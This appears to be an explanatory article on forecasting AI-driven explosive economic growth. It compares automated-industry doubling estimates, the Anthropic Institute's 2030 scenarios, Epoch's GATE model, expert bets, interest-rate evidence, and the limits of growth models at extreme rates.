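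Old production methods become attractive again for the same reason. A 1947 steel mill employed more people than a modern one but used less machinery per tonne of steel. The maximum reinvestment rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947. Binder matched 97 of the 398 sectors to older tables and used a computer to choose the cheapest method for each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Combined with the other savings, this supports a central estimate of a four-to-eight-month doubling time at emergency utilization, before accounting for consumption.

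The savings on offices and other facilities for people are the most convincing part of this estimate. The rest requires more guesswork about how flimsy a machine can be or whether an old factory's product is the same as a new one's. Building delays also limit the gain. Doubling the productivity of machines would raise growth from 0.8 to 1.6 a year without delays, but only from 0.49 to 0.75 if all new capital takes a year to become useful.

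*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, describes a longer, three-stage sequence. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, and physical output could rise tenfold within a few years. In the second, robot factories replace the workers and reproduce about once a year. In the third, machines build products from individual molecules and could copy themselves in days or weeks.

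The second stage agrees well with Binder's calculation, though the two are not entirely independent because both start from present-day production methods. The first stage looks too fast. In the transition model, energy output takes almost five years to grow eightfold, even with full automation, emergency utilization, no building delays and no growth in consumption. To beat that pace, people directed by AI would need much better technology or far more efficient use of existing equipment. The third stage rests partly on analogies with living things. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for industry that doubles weekly in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, but it cannot be tested with input-output tables because no such industry exists.

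### Chips, repairs, customers and permission

Chip factories are among the most complex and slowest to build, so they could limit how fast automated industry grows. Binder, commenting online as djbinder, replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more factories at once can compensate for long building times. But Binder had not studied chips in detail, and a shortage could be hidden inside one of the broader sectors. Even an input that makes up a small share of costs can limit growth if its production can't grow as fast as everything else. If chip production could double only every three years, the economy eventually couldn't grow much faster than that unless each chip did more work.

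Much of the knowledge needed to run chip factories exists only in the heads of their staff. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart production from the textbooks. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, however, expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because it would be profitable, and expects capable AI to work out the rest by trial and error.

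They also disagree about robots. Lee points out that a robot that breaks down every week is useless, however cheaply a factory can make it. In Binder's figures, a robot that can't be repaired has to last at least six weeks to pay for itself. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or more affordable, easily repaired robots. Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does. If so, existing designs could become useful quite suddenly. The first few years of large-scale use should show who is right, because repair costs and time between breakdowns are easy to measure.

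People may also have to keep doing a few tasks for a long time. Binder argues that if they still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone else could move to that task. This assumes, as in the optimistic case from the discussion of bottlenecks, that freed workers are as productive as those already doing the job. They may not be. In Lee's example, a mine in Chile needs people on site with the right skills, so former accountants in Ohio couldn't do much to fill a shortage there.

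Another objection is that nobody would buy so much output. In the early years, most of it would be machines, power stations and factories, bought by expanding companies. Those companies would invest only if they expected customers eventually, but there is plenty of unmet demand. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If output doubled every 2.2 years, it would reach that level in about seven years. Further growth would depend on new kinds of consumption or on governments competing to build weapons. But poor people's needs create demand only if they have money to spend, and automation could take away their wages.

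Governments may refuse permission to build. The third part of Binder's series assumes that AI removes all regulatory delays, which is a political assumption. Ordinary waits for permits would slow growth less than slow construction would, because no materials sit idle during the wait and companies can apply years ahead.

Outright bans are a bigger threat. Binder argues that bans would mostly move robot factories elsewhere, since any country that allowed the factories would soon be much richer than its neighbours. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage here. But a country that allowed the factories would at first need chips, machine tools and raw materials from abroad, so a few major suppliers acting together could hold it back for years.

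## Setting out the transition year by year

Growth as fast as the previous section describes requires machines that can do almost everything, including physical work, and the economy of late 2026 is a long way from that. Turning a view about AI into a forecast means putting dates on the steps in between, so that people can check the forecast against each year's data.

### The starting point in late 2026

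Building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom, the economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Business Today gave a much larger figure, crediting AI-related capital spending with 1.39 percentage points of US growth over the four quarters to September, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Imports probably explain most of the gap, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself, and most of the money spent on US data centres pays for imported equipment.

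Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If firms spend $500 billion on data centres this year and the same next year, the second year's spending adds nothing to growth. *Proof Pending* (2026), a commentary by the investment firm AllianceBernstein, concludes that productivity will have to drive growth once the spending peaks. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains so far "debatable and not large". Any path to explosive growth therefore starts from an economy in which people are building a great deal of AI, but its use has barely affected output.

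### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios to 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) convert assumptions about AI into figures for the US economy up to the start of 2030. Their extreme scenario is the one with 15% growth mentioned in the first section. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

Their model has two groups of workers. Cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, employ 62% of workers, and AI affects only these. Builders, cleaners, drivers and everyone else make up the other group. Three numbers then describe AI's reach: the share of the economy's tasks that it can do, the share of cases in which people actually use it for them, and the saving in each case. The gain in productivity is roughly

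labour share × tasks AI can do × cases in which people use it × saving per case

where the saving is the fall in cost, measured as a natural logarithm. In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

| Inputs for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Cases in which people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
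| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated one | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

| Results for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
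| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimate that in mid-2026 AI could do 14% of tasks and people used it in 10% of those cases, so it took part in 1.4% of all work. The 14% comes from data on the tasks people use Anthropic's Claude models for. The 10% is a judgement based on US Census Bureau surveys, in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues assume that the 14% and the 10% both grow along S-curves, from which one can calculate the share of work done with AI at the start of each year.

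| Share of all work done with AI | Mid-2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 2.6% | 7.5% | 17% | 30% |

During 2027 the share grows by about a third in the modest scenario, doubles in the substantial one and almost triples in the extreme one. The differences take much longer to show up in GDP. By the productivity formula, AI adds about 2% to productivity in 2027 even in the extreme scenario, then 4.5% in 2028 and 7% in 2029. Forecasters could therefore tell the scenarios apart a year or more earlier by measuring how much work people do with AI than by looking at growth figures.

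### Wages, jobs and the labour share along the way

The labour share falls because automation takes a task's whole wage bill away from workers, however small the saving. Suppose a firm pays workers $100 for a task and a machine then does it for $90. Output becomes only $10 cheaper to produce, but workers lose $100 of income. They regain some of that through lower prices and other jobs. How much they regain depends on how easily the economy can add machines, because when machines are scarce, their owners collect most of the gain from automation.

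In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because workers receive 45% of an economy that is a third larger, which equals about 60% of the economy without AI. Capital owners earn 81% more. Cognitive workers together earn 31% less, and other workers together gain almost as much as cognitive workers lose. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined.

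Automation can harm cognitive workers through lower pay or lost jobs. Korinek and colleagues assume that pay moves halfway to its new level each year. If it adjusted at once, pay in cognitive occupations would fall by 42% and unemployment among these workers would be 2.6%. If it adjusted very slowly, their pay would be 3% higher than without AI, but 24% of them would be unemployed. Low unemployment in 2029 would therefore be weak evidence against rapid automation unless their pay had also held steady.

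### Investment and research in the scenarios

In every scenario GDP rises by much more than productivity, because higher returns attract more capital. In the extreme scenario, productivity is 13% higher and the capital stock 56% larger than without AI. At the paper's ratio of 3.5 dollars of capital per dollar of output, the extra capital comes to about $65 trillion within three and a half years, or almost $19 trillion a year. The US now invests about $4 trillion a year in structures, equipment and housing, and its annual GDP is a little over $30 trillion.

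Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital respond faster than historical saving rates would allow. They justify this by arguing that data centres take only a year or two to build and that investors worldwide can finance them. Even so, $19 trillion a year is about 15% of world output. When they make capital harder to add, GDP is 21% higher in 2030 instead of 32%, and the average wage is 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher. Even this version requires almost $40 trillion of extra capital. The extreme scenario's output therefore looks too high for 2030, even if AI advances as fast as assumed.

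Other features of the model lower the estimate. It doesn't include rapid progress in robots, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. Faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% in the extreme scenario, because the benefits of research build up slowly and new discoveries don't speed up automation. The model therefore can't produce the hyperbolic growth that Davidson and colleagues found. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion web page, reports that more than one outside reviewer thought the model underestimates how much AI could accelerate technological progress. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others felt that the modest one understates what is already visible in the data.

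### Why GATE gives faster growth

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) is a model of the world economy by the research group Epoch AI. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in its default simulation may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and may exceed 30% a year once AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI can do 50% of tasks and growth is 15%.

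Much of the difference comes from how many digital workers each model allows. In GATE, once AI can do a task, more chips and better software keep increasing how much of it gets done. In the extreme scenario, AI makes each task only 2.2 times as productive by 2030. GATE also leaves out the delay between AI being able to do a task and firms using it, and it doesn't model the robots that manual tasks require. The Anthropic Institute's model includes the delay and excludes manual tasks.

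Investment differs even more. GATE calculates that, to make the most of AI, the world should have invested $25 trillion in 2025, over 100 times what the United States actually spent on AI computing that year. Potlogea and Ho don't know exactly why the gap is so large. They suggest that investors may expect regulation, that they may doubt they will capture the benefits, or that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see.

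Potlogea and Ho also ran a version with three added obstacles: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can ever automate, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. In this version, growth is 12% a year at 40% automation and still becomes explosive around full automation. This is good evidence that fast growth in models of this kind doesn't depend on optimistic assumptions about workers changing jobs. It is weaker evidence about dates, because the default version predicted 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely.

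The formula for infinite productivity from the discussion of bottlenecks shows how long such a boom could last. Labour receives about 60% of income, so 30% of its tasks make up 18% of costs. With GATE's default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, machines that became infinitely productive at those tasks would raise output by 36% if nobody changed jobs and by 66% if every affected worker did. Growth of 20% a year would use up that gain in two or three years. For growth to continue at that rate, automation would have to reach 40% of tasks, then 50%, almost without a pause.

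GATE is useful for exploring what would happen if automation and investment both kept accelerating. The Anthropic Institute's approach is better for a dated forecast to 2030 because a forecaster can compare each of its inputs with data.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively, but they consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline for growth over the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once.

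1. **Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.** Electricity and information technology took decades to spread widely enough to raise productivity, as the IMF (2026) points out, and many firms are experimenting with AI while only a smaller group uses it at scale. The best reply is that AI arrives through computers and networks that firms already own, and people have adopted it faster than earlier technologies. This works well for office software. It is less convincing for hospitals or building sites, where firms would have to reorganize the work or buy robots.

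2. **People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.** If they spend their extra income on human company, or on scarce land and materials, growth falls towards the pace of those things. The usual reply is that machines will take over more of the remaining tasks, and Jones and Tonetti's simulations show how much depends on the speed at which they do. A rapidly growing economy would also spend much of its income on power stations and robots rather than on human company.

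3. **Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.** *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that an economy built on mass markets must decline once automation takes away its customers' wages. But workers' total income doesn't fall in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, and the owners of capital have far more to spend or invest. If they did neither, demand could still fall short. The model can't test this because it leaves out shortages of demand.

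4. **AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.** Attacks could do great damage, but slowing growth year after year takes more than that. If they destroyed 5% of output every year, growth would fall in the first year and then recover, because the same share would be missing from both years of each later comparison. To keep holding growth down, the losses would have to rise every year, or fear of attacks would have to stop firms from using AI.

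5. **AI automates research, so technology advances explosively.** Ideas are getting harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes research showing that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth per person constant. With returns to research of one third, this gives growth of about 1.8% a year, close to the historical rate. By the same calculation, an effort that doubled every year would give 26%. The reply to Moll and Imas is that AI could make research effort double that often. US capacity for AI computing grew by more than 200% a year between 2023 and 2025, according to the newsletter *Import AI 459*. But computing is only part of research, and laboratories can't triple every year.

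The fifth assumption isn't strictly necessary. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with almost no contribution from faster research in the wider economy, although its companion page notes that AI would probably have to improve itself to become that capable. In the AK model, full automation is enough for explosive growth even if technology doesn't improve.

A list of conditions can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each of the five conditions had an 80% chance of holding (an invented figure) and they were independent, all five would hold only a third of the time. But an AI that could automate most of the economy would probably also be good at research and at defending computers, so meeting one condition makes others more likely. The joint probability is therefore between a third and 80%, and a forecaster should estimate each condition assuming that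 the earlier ones hold.

### The order in which signs would appear

AI research can accelerate before the rest of the economy because it takes place mainly on computers, inside the companies that develop the models. Computing investment also comes early, because firms have to build data centres before they can sell their services. Cognitive services, such as accounting and customer support, follow as other firms reorganize around AI. Robots and heavy industry probably come last, because they require factories, minerals and power as well as software. The stages would overlap, and computing investment is already well under way.

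| Stage | What to measure | Latest reading | On a path to explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Strength of the feedback loop | 0.56 or less | Above 1 |
| Computing investment | US spending on AI computing | $219 billion in 2025 | Keeps growing rapidly and pays for itself |
| Cognitive services | Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% in mid-2026 | 7.5% by early 2028, 30% by 2030 |
| Robots | Humanoid robots made per year | 16,000 in 2025 | Millions by about 2030 |
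| Heavy industry | Machinery's share of US output | 1.1% | Rises towards 17% |

Spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024, according to *Import AI 459*, a growth rate of about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, it would exceed $3 trillion in 2028, almost a tenth of US GDP. Growth will therefore have to slow unless AI is earning very large revenues by then. A slowdown around 2028 would by itself be little evidence about AI's long-run potential, but a slowdown along with weak revenues would be evidence against the fast path.

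Growth could also rise and then fall between the cognitive and physical stages. Cognitive labour is about 37% of all costs in the Anthropic Institute's model. At its elasticity of 0.5, infinite productivity in all that work would raise output by 60% if nobody changed jobs, and by 155% if everyone did. The extreme scenario has already gained 32% by the start of 2030. If AI continued to add 13 points a year, it would use up the remaining gain between 2031 and 2035. This rough calculation ignores other investment, but it means a single year of 15% growth could be the peak of a boom in office work. Robots would have to be ready within a few years for the acceleration to continue, and even then heavy industry would take years to double.

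### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed more formal tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, growth accelerates if computing can substitute well enough for other inputs. If it does, productivity growth should speed up, capital should receive a rising share of income and grow faster than output, and computing should make up more and more of the capital stock. Nordhaus found that most of the tests failed and concluded that a singularity was not near.

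Data from 2026 are mixed. The clearest positive sign is that capital's share of US income has risen since 2000 as labour's share has fallen, but most of that shift came before modern AI. Productivity growth has not clearly accelerated. Computers' share of private business income was lower in the latest data than in 2000, although US spending on AI computing rose from about 0.1% of GDP in 2023 to 0.7% in 2025.

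It is too early for AI to have changed the ratio of capital to output, because the $219 billion the United States spent on AI computing in 2025 is about 0.2% of its capital stock. In the extreme scenario, the ratio of capital to output rises from 3.5 to about 4.1 by 2030, which would be easy to see.

The tests are safer for confirming automation than for giving early warning of it, because national accounts record its effects only after it has happened. A stable labour share in 2030 would also not rule out rapid automation. Aghion and colleagues show that capital's share can remain constant, well below 100%, even when automation is almost complete, because spending shifts to the tasks that people still do.

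### What experts and the public expect

Karger and colleagues' survey for the Forecasting Research Institute found AI researchers more optimistic about growth than economists. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, cites a growth figure of 5.3% from the survey's AI experts, far below the rates that many people in the industry predict. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports another finding from the institute, that roughly four in five people in each group thought the world would have changed little by the end of 2030. In the same article, Jack Clark of Anthropic argues that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions resembling a singularity. The extreme scenario has the same GDP, so repeating the headline without the condition presents a scenario as a forecast.

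Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked about AI's abilities and use rather than about growth, then ran each person's answers through their model. The median result was growth of 5.3% by 2030, and the middle half of results ranged from 3% to 10%. The typical respondent expected AI to match professionals at six of the eight listed tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. About 30% thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suited it. Because the model supplied the growth rates, the results show which inputs people disagree about, not how much growth the public expects.

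The economist Tom Cunningham collects published forecasts of AI's effect on growth. Economists are mostly at the low end and technologists at the high end. According to Moll and Imas, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has suggested 10% to 15% a year. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s. Gad Levanon, quoted by EconoTimes, expects 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession.

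A list like this shows the range of opinion, but its average means little. The forecasts use different measures. A total gain of 7% over ten years adds only about 0.7 points a year to growth, while growth of 7% a year nearly doubles output over the same period. Most of the forecasters also lose nothing if they are wrong, and people with unusual views may publish more.

Some published growth paths would also be physically hard to achieve. According to the critical newsletter *FP! Week In Review #41*, the scenario *AI 2040* has GDP growing by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037. In Binder's calculation, even fully automated industry running around the clock takes more than a year to double in size once people consume part of its output.

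### A bet on 15% growth by 2033

In August 2026 Moll and the investor Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person is at least 15% above the highest quarterly level it had reached by a year earlier. A rebound from a recession doesn't count, because the comparison is with the previous peak. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

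The original stakes were $60,000 on fast growth against $240,000 on slower growth. By September the total had grown to $425,000, according to Smith, and Imas had joined Moll's side. The extreme scenario would settle the bet early. Its logarithmic growth rate of 15.4% corresponds to a rise of about 16% in output per person over the year to the start of 2030.

At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20%. The bet shows only that some people thought the chance was higher than that and others thought it was lower, so 20% isn't a market estimate. The fast-growth side also collects only in a world where most investors have probably become richer, which makes each dollar they win worth less to them. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to income, and the bettors would be 50% richer in that world (an invented figure), the break-even chance rises to 27%.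 The terms have no escrow, so each side also has to trust the other to pay.

A similar bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders partly solves these problems by paying in shares of a stock market fund, whose value would probably rise in a boom. According to *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if world output or energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043. The odds are again four to one, but the growth threshold is twice as high and the deadline is nine years later. The energy condition would settle the bet even if GDP did not reflect the boom.

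EconoTimes reports that Robin Hanson has taken Moll's side of the 2033 bet, even though his extrapolation of past eras pointed to an economy that doubles within weeks. These positions are compatible, since someone can expect an enormous acceleration eventually and still think seven years is too soon.

### What interest rates and investment imply

People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so expectations of rapid growth should raise interest rates. The saving formula from the previous section, turned around, gives the size of the effect:

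real interest rate = ρ + η × growth per person

As before, ρ is impatience and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If η is one and expected growth rises from 2% to 7%, real interest rates should rise by five percentage points. Long-term rates that stayed low would then be strong evidence that investors don't expect a boom.

Uncertainty weakens this test considerably. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) study an economy in which expected long-term growth is about 7% but very risky. In their model, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because people also save more in case the boom never comes. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three percentage points. Safe rates could therefore stay fairly low even if investors thought a boom quite likely.

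High rates are ambiguous too. They can mean that markets expect AI to raise growth, which is how AllianceBernstein interpreted high long-term bond yields in June 2026. Inflation and government deficits also push up yields, as does borrowing to build data centres, whether or not the data centres are profitable.

Wachter and Wachter use investment as their main evidence. They find that, if AI companies' spending plans are rational, the companies must expect productivity in the AI sector to rise about 2.7-fold. Total GDP growth by 2030 would then be 5 to 58 percentage points higher than otherwise, depending on whether further booms follow. Windfall Trust, in its AI economics newsletter *Brief #13*, considers the 5-point case the most useful for decisions because the higher figures depend on speculative further booms. A gain of 5 points lies between the modest and substantial scenarios.

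This approach shows what companies believe if they are investing for profit in the ordinary way. But a company might overspend because it fears falling behind a rival, or because it expects to take profits from other firms without adding much to total output. Investment isn't independent evidence for the industry's forecasts either, because some executives who predict double-digit growth also decide how much their companies spend.

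## Finding where a growth model stops being valid

Economists designed most growth models to explain economies in which output per person grows by about 2% a year. In Davidson's study for Open Philanthropy, models of this kind produce explosive growth when machines can replace workers. The altered equations may be right, but nobody has tested them at such growth rates, and a curve can fit two thousand years of data and then fail badly, as von Foerster's population formula did. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). To judge such forecasts, it helps to know where each model's assumptions stop holding.

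### A ceiling that early data can't show

Suppose that growth each year equals 3% times Y, where Y is output in multiples of today's. This is the e = 1 case from the first section, so output goes to infinity after 33.3 years. The infinite result means that the equation lacks a term for whatever would stop growth. If some scarce input limits output to 100 times today's level, a simple way to add the missing term is

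growth rate = 3% × Y × (1 − Y/100)

The new factor is 0.99 today, which lowers growth only from 3% to 2.97%.

| Output (multiples of today's) | Year reached without a ceiling | Year reached with a ceiling | Growth rate without a ceiling | Growth rate with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.9 | 6% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 25.0 | 25.5 | 12% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 30.0 | 30.8 | 30% | 27% |
| 50 | 32.7 | 34.2 | 150% | 75% |
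| 90 | 33.0 | 35.2 | 270% | 27% |
| 99 | 33.0 | 36.1 | 297% | 3% |

The two economies reach ten times today's output less than a year apart. By year 34, output in the first has already gone to infinity, while growth in the second is close to its peak of 75% and about to collapse.

Data from the early years can't show which equation is right. When output has doubled, the two growth rates differ by 0.12 percentage points. If booms and recessions typically moved annual growth by one point, a statistician would need about 280 years of data to detect a gap that small.

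The height of the ceiling affects peak growth much more than early growth. With a ceiling at 20 times today's output, the first doubling takes 17.9 years, just over a year longer than with no ceiling, but growth never exceeds 15%. Growth can reach 30% only if the ceiling is at least 40 times today's output. Anyone who extrapolates this curve to explosive growth is therefore also predicting that output has no ceiling below that level.

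Ord shows that, in general, whether growth reaches infinity depends on the strength of feedback at every size, including sizes nobody has observed. A measured loop total above one is therefore only some evidence for an explosion, and a total below one is only some evidence against it. Limits can also apply to the speed of growth. A maximum yearly increase would make growth linear, and a maximum growth rate would make it exponential.

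Occasionally an infinite value comes only from the choice of unit. In Ord's example, a machine's average time between failures goes to infinity when its reliability reaches 100%, which is possible, unlike an infinite tonnage of steel.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use history to roughly estimate the chance that a limit nobody has noticed will appear in time to matter. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the farming era, and one new limit, the slow growth of population, appeared along the way. From this, a rule of thumb for rare events gives a 40% chance of another limit before growth speeds up another tenfold. They think the true chance is smaller, because the obvious candidates, such as land and energy, would still allow a lot of growth. The 40% rests on a single past limit, so it is only a starting point.

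### Parameters from a slower economy

Growth models treat the returns to research, the elasticity of substitution and the rate of depreciation as constants, but economists estimated them while people did most of the work and conditions changed slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues show that dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives the exact return to research only while progress is steady. Suppose the true return is one, and efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year when effort starts to grow ninefold a year. Progress takes time to catch up, so the same calculation gives a return of 0.5 at first, 0.75 after one year and 0.9 after two. This example assumes a value of 0.5 for both the gain from adding researchers and the rate at which ideas become harder to find, which together determine the return. The method would therefore underestimate the return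 just as an acceleration began.

The return can also change. For example, training an AI model might take two steps that use equal amounts of computing, only one of which AI can improve. At first, making that step 1% more efficient makes the whole process 0.5% more efficient. Once the step is ten times as efficient, the whole process is only 1.8 times as efficient, and another 1% improvement adds just 0.09%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress sustains its own acceleration for a while and then stalls. Some steps also have hard limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

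Erdil and Besiroglu use a return of 0.32 for the whole economy. With that value, growth is hyperbolic even if doubling all machines and AI workers raises output by only 0.68 of a doubling. The Foundation for American Innovation expects the return to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. It also doubts that returns in one industry add up to returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria might use its profits to get better at making pizza, but people eventually have enough pizza and want hamburgers, and many of the pizzeria's discoveries don't help with those. The foundation doesn't estimate how fast the return would fall, and the return could instead rise if copies of the best AI model replaced average researchers. Its argument is a reason to use a wide range of returns, including some close to zero.

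The elasticity of substitution causes even more trouble. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at 90% of tasks and everyone moves to the remaining 10%. By the formula from the discussion of bottlenecks, output rises 66-fold with the lowest estimate and 49-million-fold with the highest. This uncertainty about the elasticity matters little in a forecast of next year's wages, but here it makes the answer useless. These results also depend on the assumption of infinite productivity. If machines add only nine times as much work to each task as people do now, output can't rise more than tenfold, whatever the elasticity.

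Depreciation is easy to overlook because it is small today. In a simple model with no technological progress and negligible depreciation, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30% if an AI worker costs $15,000 to build and society invests 20% of its output. If 30% of the machines wore out each year, society would have to invest 40% to grow as fast, with half of that going to replacements. If AI workers needed ten times as much computing, which is within the range of estimates for the human brain, the required share would be 100% even without depreciation.

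Faster progress also makes machines lose value sooner. A machine that still works perfectly is worth much less once next year's model costs half as much, so its owner has to earn back the price more quickly. Depreciation rates from the past few decades leave out most of this effect.

### How much people would save

Many growth models take investment from a rule that Frank Ramsey published in 1928 and that David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans developed into a standard model in 1965. A household can spend a dollar now, or invest it and spend the proceeds next year. It saves up to the point at which both options are worth the same to it:

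1 + return = (1 + impatience) × (1 + growth of consumption)^η

This is the earlier saving formula in yearly steps. As before, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The table shows the return at which a household would not want to save more or less, if impatience is 4% a year.

| Growth of consumption | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 6% | 8% |
| 30% a year | 35% | 76% |

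*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) also gives an interest rate of about 35% for growth of 30%. At 2% growth, the two values of η imply returns only two percentage points apart, so they are hard to distinguish in ordinary data. At 30% growth, the gap is about 40 points. A household that expects to be ten times richer in nine years has little reason to save unless returns are very high, and nobody has observed how people save in that situation.

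The rule also fails when a few people own the AI companies, because it describes one household that stands for everyone. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) separates the typical household from these owners. In its main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. With the paper's η of four, a dollar after the advance is worth about three times as much to this household as a dollar today, but only a fifth as much to someone whose consumption rose with the total, so no average household can represent both. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen's preface lists errors in it, but this calculation needs only the basic set-up. If the household's loss is severe enough, the model gives an infinite price for AI shares, which is another sign that the equation is being used outside its valid range.

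People may also save for reasons that the Ramsey rule leaves out. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation*, a household's wealth determines how much AI labour it will control, so households save partly to become wealthier than others. Erdil and Besiroglu add that AI could concentrate wealth among people who save a lot. Both effects would raise investment, while expecting to be richer in the future would lower it.

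A chance of catastrophe works like extra impatience, since people have less reason to save for a future that may not come. Suppose, for illustration, that people see a 5% chance each year of a disaster that makes their savings worthless. With a return of 35%, impatience of 4% and an η of 1.5, they would plan for consumption to grow by about 15% a year, down from 19% without the risk.

The risk of catastrophe also changes what a far-sighted planner would want. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) favors an η above one, so that even unlimited consumption would bring only a finite gain in welfare. At η = 2, doubling consumption brings half of the maximum gain, and a tenfold rise brings 90%. A planner with such an η would give up a lot of growth to reduce the risk of extinction. But the paper warns that how individuals spread their spending over time may not indicate how much risk humanity as a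 whole would accept.

### Property, prices, buyers and rivals

Growth equations depend on institutions but rarely include them explicitly. The table shows the role of four common assumptions and how they can fail, with invented numbers for two of the failures. The last row uses the earlier economy of 100 machines, which grows by 30% a year.

| Assumption | Role in the equations | What happens if it fails |
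|---|---|---|
| Property is secure | Investors keep the full return | A 10% yearly risk of seizure cuts a 35% return to 21.5% |
| Prices are competitive | An input's share of income equals its strength in the feedback loop | Monopoly profits make capital look stronger than it is |
| People are the final buyers | Prices measure what one more unit is worth to a person | Output can grow without people living better |
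| There is no arms race | All investment adds to productive capital | If a quarter of investment goes into rivalry, growth falls from 30% to 20% |

The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that present institutions could survive anything close to explosive growth. It argues that Erdil and Besiroglu are implicitly predicting massive violations of property rights, because existing owners and rules would stand in the way. It considers China's 10% growth a weak precedent because China started from a much lower income, so the absolute changes were smaller than those explosive growth would bring to a rich country. This is a good objection to assuming that today's laws would stay in place, but a weaker objection to explosive growth itself, since governments could change the laws to get that growth.

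When prices are competitive, economists can use an input's share of income to estimate how strongly it affects output. Suppose instead that a firm with $100 in sales spends $40 on wages and $20 on machines, and keeps $40 as monopoly profit. If statisticians count the profit as income from capital, capital's share is 60%. But machines are only a third of the firm's costs, so 1% more machines raise output by about 0.33%, not 0.6%. A loop total that uses the larger figure is too high.

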